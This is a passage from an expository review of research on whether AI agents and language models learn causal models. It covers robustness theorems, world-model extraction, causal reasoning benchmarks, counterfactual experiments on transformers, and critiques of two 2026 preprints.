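For almost every task of this kind, the best policies under all these shifts determine the complete causal diagram and its probabilities for all variables that influence the utility, including those the agent cannot see. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the error in the recovered probabilities is roughly proportional to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to calculate policies with low regret under these shifts. The decisions of a perfectly robust agent are almost always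 enough to answer every question about interventions, whereas observations alone almost never are, by the causal hierarchy theorem.

### Reading the model from an agent's decisions

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a farmer must decide whether to spray some fields. Spraying a field with blight gains one point, spraying a healthy field loses one, and not spraying scores zero. Blight affects 80% of wet fields and 60% of dry ones, and 25% of the fields are wet. The farmer can see neither the soil nor the blight, but knows what changes other people have made to the fields. An observer knows the scoring and sees only whether the farmer sprays.

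Someone now wets the soil in a share q of the fields and removes all the blight from the rest. The farmer can't tell the fields apart, so spraying gains an average of

$$q(0.8-0.2)-(1-q)=1.6q-1$$

points per field. A farmer with no regret therefore starts to spray when q passes 62.5%. The observer doesn't know that the blight rate on wet soil is 80%. But for any blight rate p above one half, the farmer starts to spray at q = 1/(2p), so the observer can calculate p from the switching point.

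| Change to the soil in a share q of the fields | Farmer starts to spray at | Blight rate the observer infers |
|---|---|---|
| Made wet | q = 62.5% | 80% |
| Made dry | q = 83.3% | 60% |
| Left alone | q = 76.9% | 65% |

The first two rows show that wetting the soil changes the blight rate, so soil moisture affects blight. The causal diagram has no loops, so blight cannot also affect moisture. The last row gives the proportion of fields that are naturally wet, because 65% is a quarter of the way from 60% to 80%. The observer has recovered the whole causal model from yes-or-no decisions about spraying.

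A farmer who had learned only that wet soil and blight occur together might believe that blight makes the soil wet. The farmer would then expect wetting the soil to leave the blight rate at 65%, and would not spray until q reached 76.9%. At q = 70%, the farmer would lose an average of 0.12 points per field because of this mistake. Records of undisturbed fields fit both this belief and the correct one, just as the same data fitted models A and B in Schölkopf's argument.

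If the farmer's regret can be as high as 0.05 points per field, the switch may come between 59.4% and 65.6%. The observer then knows only that the blight rate on wet soil is between 76% and 84%. If the rate on dry soil were 78%, the observer could not tell whether moisture affects blight.

### What the theorem requires

The agent has to cope with interventions on every relevant variable, and no realistic test could cover so many. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer shifts to have learned part of the causal model. This helps to explain how non-causal features could improve accuracy in new environments, as Nastl and Hardt found. Their environments differed in limited ways, so doing well in them did not require a complete causal model.

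The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not change the environment. This is true of a classifier but not of most robots and game-playing programs, although Richens and Everitt expect the proof to extend to them. The theorem further requires that the best decision depend on the distribution. The same procedure sorts a list correctly whatever numbers are likely to appear, so a system could sort perfectly under every distribution without a causal model. Some shifts, such as a change in how a hospital selects its patients, are not interventions on the original variables, so the theorem does not cover them.

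Telling the agent which shift has occurred makes the result stronger, even though it may look like an unrealistic advantage. Adapting to an unknown shift is harder than adapting to a known one, so it requires at least the same knowledge.

In the theorem, "learned a causal model" means only that someone who knows the variables and the utility could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions. An agent that looked up the best decision for every shift in an enormous table would meet this definition. A practical system that handles shifts it has never encountered probably uses something more compact, but the theorem does not show that it stores a causal model separately or reasons with one.

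### Accurate prediction does not require a causal model

The implication from robustness to causal knowledge doesn't apply to systems that predict well only on their training distribution. On the data shared by models A and B, for example, a network could reach the lowest possible error without representing either causal direction.

Richens and Everitt consider a classifier that has to adapt both when something changes the inputs and when something changes the labels. They conclude that no training method can guarantee good decisions under both kinds of shift if the training data do not reveal whether the inputs cause the labels or the labels cause the inputs. The learner therefore has to solve a problem of causal discovery.

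An agent may need a causal model to succeed across many environments, so training it to do so would give it an incentive to learn one. But it can't learn the model if the data don't contain enough information to work it out. Whether language models have acquired causal knowledge therefore depends heavily on what their training data contain.

### New goals and new environments

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. Here a "world model" gives the probability that an action will lead from one state to another. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps to complete, or a choice between such sequences.

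The proof again uses the agent's choices. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability. An observer gives a robot the goal of either signalling "low" and then having the door open at most 30 times in 100 presses, or signalling "high" and having it open more often. A capable robot will pick whichever option is more likely to succeed. By varying the number 30, the observer can find where the robot's choice changes, and so estimate the probability.

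Let P be the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate recovered from the agent. If, for every goal of up to n steps, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, then

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 when n is 10 and 0.07 when n is 101. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.9) must still contain an accurate model if it can do so for very long goals, and the error of that model is at most 0.07 when n is 1,001. But the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not contain any information about these probabilities.

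Richens and colleagues tried the method on an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model was still accurate on average. Its error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that somewhat less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model.

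The two results together imply that adapting to new goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to new environments. Suppose a button turns on a heater and a warning light at the same instant. A robot that knows this can use the button for any goal involving the heater and the light. It doesn't need to know which one powers the other unless someone disconnects one of them. An assistant that handles a wide range of requests may therefore still lack the causal knowledge to cope when its surroundings change.

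### Text as a record of experiments

A network that learns from a fixed dataset is a passive learner, because it does not choose what happens. Its data can still record other people's interventions, whereas observational data comes from settings where nobody intervened. A student who reads laboratory notebooks learns passively from interventions, and a language model could do the same from the reports of trials and repairs in web text.

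Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested whether a network could learn to experiment in this way. They generated causal diagrams over five variables, A to E, and recorded an expert's actions on each diagram. The expert set every variable in turn and observed the effects. It was then told to make one variable as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. They trained the network only to predict the expert's actions from these records.

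In the training records, D never influenced E, even indirectly, but in the hardest test, setting D was the best way to raise E. The network now chose its own actions and still got close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best strategy better than they matched any of four simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value or following correlations. It had learned how to use the results of an experiment, including results unlike any in its training data. Observing the variables without intervening was not enough.

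In another test, only five of ten variables mattered in each case, and a cue marked which five. The network learned to experiment on exactly those five, even for combinations that had never occurred in training. Lampinen and colleagues also report that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text, could generalise a strategy for experimenting from a few examples in its prompt that included explanations and reasoning.

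The experiments with small networks are good evidence that predicting someone else's actions can teach a system to infer causes and act on them. However, the training records were unusually helpful because each contained a complete set of experiments followed by the best possible use of the results, with the variables already separated and labelled. Web text is full of incomplete, mistaken and selective reports, so a language model may learn much less from it.

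### The causal parrots argument

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, take the opposite view, that language models may talk about causality but are not causal. Text contains causal facts as well as records of events. A language model trained on many statements that altitude lowers temperature can therefore answer a question about mountains by learning which words go together, without a model of the atmosphere.

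Willig and colleagues, whom Lampinen and colleagues quote, say that language models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data". They conclude that we should not expect models to generalise causally at all.

The argument is right that a correct answer about a familiar subject is poor evidence of causal reasoning. Its conclusion about generalisation goes too far, because a network trained only to predict can also learn a general method. Lampinen and colleagues' small network did so when it used a causal link absent from all its training records. Tests with unfamiliar content are needed to determine whether large language models mostly recite or also infer.

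### Early benchmarks and fresh text

Two datasets from 2023 test inference with formal problems. CLadder has 10,000 questions whose answers follow from the rules of causal inference. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) note that these questions are unsuitable for comparing models with ordinary people, because answering them takes college-level statistics and pen and paper. In Corr2Cause, a model reads statements about which variables are correlated and must judge whether a causal claim follows. The earlier example of the rain, the sprinkler and the wet lawn is a problem of this kind. Both datasets have been public for years, so newer models may have trained on them.

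Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to avoid this problem with CausalProbe-2024, a set of questions they wrote about causes and effects in news published after 1 January 2024. The training data of all four models they tested ended before then, the latest in August 2023 for Claude 3 Opus.

All four models did much worse on the new benchmark than on older ones, especially on its hard version, which includes misleading causal claims. On that version, Claude 3 Opus scored below 70%, and the much smaller LLaMA 2 7B got about half the questions right. Chi and colleagues conclude that these models retrieve causal knowledge from training and cannot work out new causal relations.

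The scores do not establish this, because the new questions differ from the old ones in more than age. The easy and hard versions use equally fresh news, so freshness can't explain why the models did worse on the hard one. A fairer test would use the same kinds of question about events before and after each model's training cutoff. Chi and colleagues also found that models did better when they could look up general background knowledge, which suggests that some mistakes came from missing facts.

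They support their conclusion by arguing that a language model is trained to predict later words from earlier ones, but causes do not always come before effects in a sentence. For example, "The school closed because of the storm" puts the effect first. Word order does vary in this way, but a model processes the whole question before it answers, so this need not lead to errors about the order of events.

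### People and models on the same causal problems

Dettki and colleagues compared the answers of four language models with answers that earlier researchers had collected from 48 people. Each problem described two independent causes of one effect. In one, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. The problem then stated whether some of these conditions held and asked how likely another was, from 0 to 100. Other versions reversed the direction of the variables, for example by making high urbanisation cause low mobility, so familiar facts about cities were not enough to answer correctly.

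The most revealing questions concern "explaining away". When the lawn is wet, for example, learning that it rained makes it less likely that the sprinkler ran. Someone who thinks only in associations tends to wrongly expect the two causes to occur together.

GPT-4o showed the strongest explaining away, followed by Claude 3 Opus and then the people. GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro erred in the opposite direction. Dettki and colleagues also fitted a causal network to each set of answers and measured how well it matched them.

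| | Correlation with people's answers | Correlation with fitted causal network |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.78 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Gemini-Pro | 0.37 | 0.67 |

The two best models' answers were thus more consistent with a causal network than people's answers were. The procedure may have favoured the models, since people answered with a slider that started at 50, which could have drawn their answers towards the middle. The network's probabilities were also fitted to each set of answers, so a high correlation means that the answers were coherent, but not that every number was right.

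These results count against the claim that models can only repeat their training text, because the better models applied causal relations that sometimes contradicted what they would have seen in training. But every problem stated the causal diagram in words, so the study tests whether a model can reason with a causal structure it is given, which is easier than inferring one from data.

All the language models in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what the models of 2026 can do. GPT-6 Astra has since succeeded in the private ARC-AGI-3 games, where it had to discover the rules by playing. This is more recent evidence about how models act, but only in small, predictable worlds.

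### Counterfactuals in small transformers

Counterfactual questions are the highest level of Pearl's hierarchy. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) tested in *Counterfactual reasoning* whether a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can answer them from examples in its prompt. They trained small transformers from scratch on sequences of numbers. In each sequence, pairs of x and y followed the rule y = βx + u, with a new slope β and new noise u. The transformer had to predict what y would have been in one of those pairs if x had been x′.

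The right answer is

$$y'=y+\beta(x'-x).$$

This is the same calculation as in Schölkopf and von Kügelgen's example, but the transformer must first estimate the slope from all the pairs and find the right pair.

With enough examples in the prompt, a 12-layer transformer came close to the lowest possible error. Attention is the part of a transformer that looks up and combines earlier items in a sequence. Networks with only attention layers could do the task, but a network without attention did no better than always guessing the average. Spreading a fixed number of attention units over more layers reduced the error. More varied training sequences also reduced it, including on test sequences from a different distribution.

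The experiment shows that a transformer can perform this kind of counterfactual reasoning, but it leaves open whether ordinary training would teach it. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo trained the networks on the correct counterfactual answers. Real data never include these, because nobody observes what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. All the training sequences also had the same causal direction, so the networks did not have to discover it.

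### Two preprints from 2026

Two single-author preprints argue that training a network to predict can lead it away from causal structure. Neither deserves much confidence until other researchers have checked it, and the first has visible problems.

Liu (2026), in *The Predictive-Causal Gap*, considers a "system" that a scientist wants to model and an "environment" that influences it. An encoder compresses both into one number and is trained to make that number predict its own next value as accurately as possible. Liu claims to prove that the best encoder can track the environment instead of the system, and that larger networks do not prevent this.

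The proof relies on an example in which the environment changes slowly and strongly affects the system. The variances and errors below follow from the example's equations.

| What the encoder records | Variance | Error in predicting its next value | Share of variation predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| System only | 2.31 | 0.174 | 92% |
| Environment only | 2.53 | 0.100 | 96% |
| Liu's best mixture | 0.07 | 0.074 | 0.2% |

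The mixture has the lowest error only because it hardly varies, since the system and the environment nearly cancel out in it. Its present value is almost useless for predicting its next one. The theorem also states that the best encoder gives the environment more weight than the system, but in this example the environment's weight is about 0.69 and the system's is about 0.72. It is also unfair to call it a causal failure when an encoder gives weight to the environment, because the environment is the main cause of what the system does next.

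Liu also trained 2,695 small networks, each with one system variable and one environment variable, and found that the encoders' sensitivity was split almost evenly between the two, with an average of 49% to the system. In the preprint, Liu extends the conclusions to language models but tests none. A language model has to predict the actual next word, so it cannot reduce its error by choosing an easier target, as these encoders could.

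Another of its experiments is more relevant, because the networks had to predict real variables. Networks that predicted both the system and the environment relied mainly on the environment in 55% of cases, compared with 24% for networks that predicted only the system. When the environment changed, the first group's median error rose by 82%, while the second group's did not rise. This suggests that what a network is trained to predict affects its robustness. However, the change made the environment noisier, so if the first group's error includes predictions of the environment, it would have risen even with a perfect model.

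*CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) examines next-word prediction more directly, using artificial sequences of variables from a known causal diagram. A variable's direct causes determine its value, but the sign of that value flips at random in, say, 10% of cases. The variable's effects depend on the value after any flip.

Suppose a variable's parents imply a value of 1, but its actual value is 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise. A second variable, caused by the first, copies the actual value. If the copy appears in the text before the value to be predicted, a network can use it to predict perfectly in training. A network that uses only the parents would predict 0.8, with an average squared error of 0.36. If the correct answer in the test is instead the value the parents imply, the network that uses the copy has an average squared error of 0.4, and the network that uses only the parents has an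 error of 0.04. Arpit proves that, in general, using effects to predict a cause can lower the training error and raise the error on this kind of test.

Whether this is a failure depends on the question. The copy is excellent evidence of what actually happened, as a symptom is evidence of a disease. It misleads only someone who wants to know what the parents would normally produce. Training on prediction rewards the use of any available clue, so something else must push the system to separate causes from effects.

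To supply that pressure, Arpit proposes altering everything except the parents and training the network to keep its prediction the same. According to the preprint, a network trained this way generalises under shift to a degree that ordinary next-word prediction cannot reach with any amount of data, and it makes similar gains on GSM8K arithmetic problems with distracting text added. But whoever alters the examples must already know which variables are the parents, so the method puts causal knowledge into the training data instead of extracting it from prediction alone.
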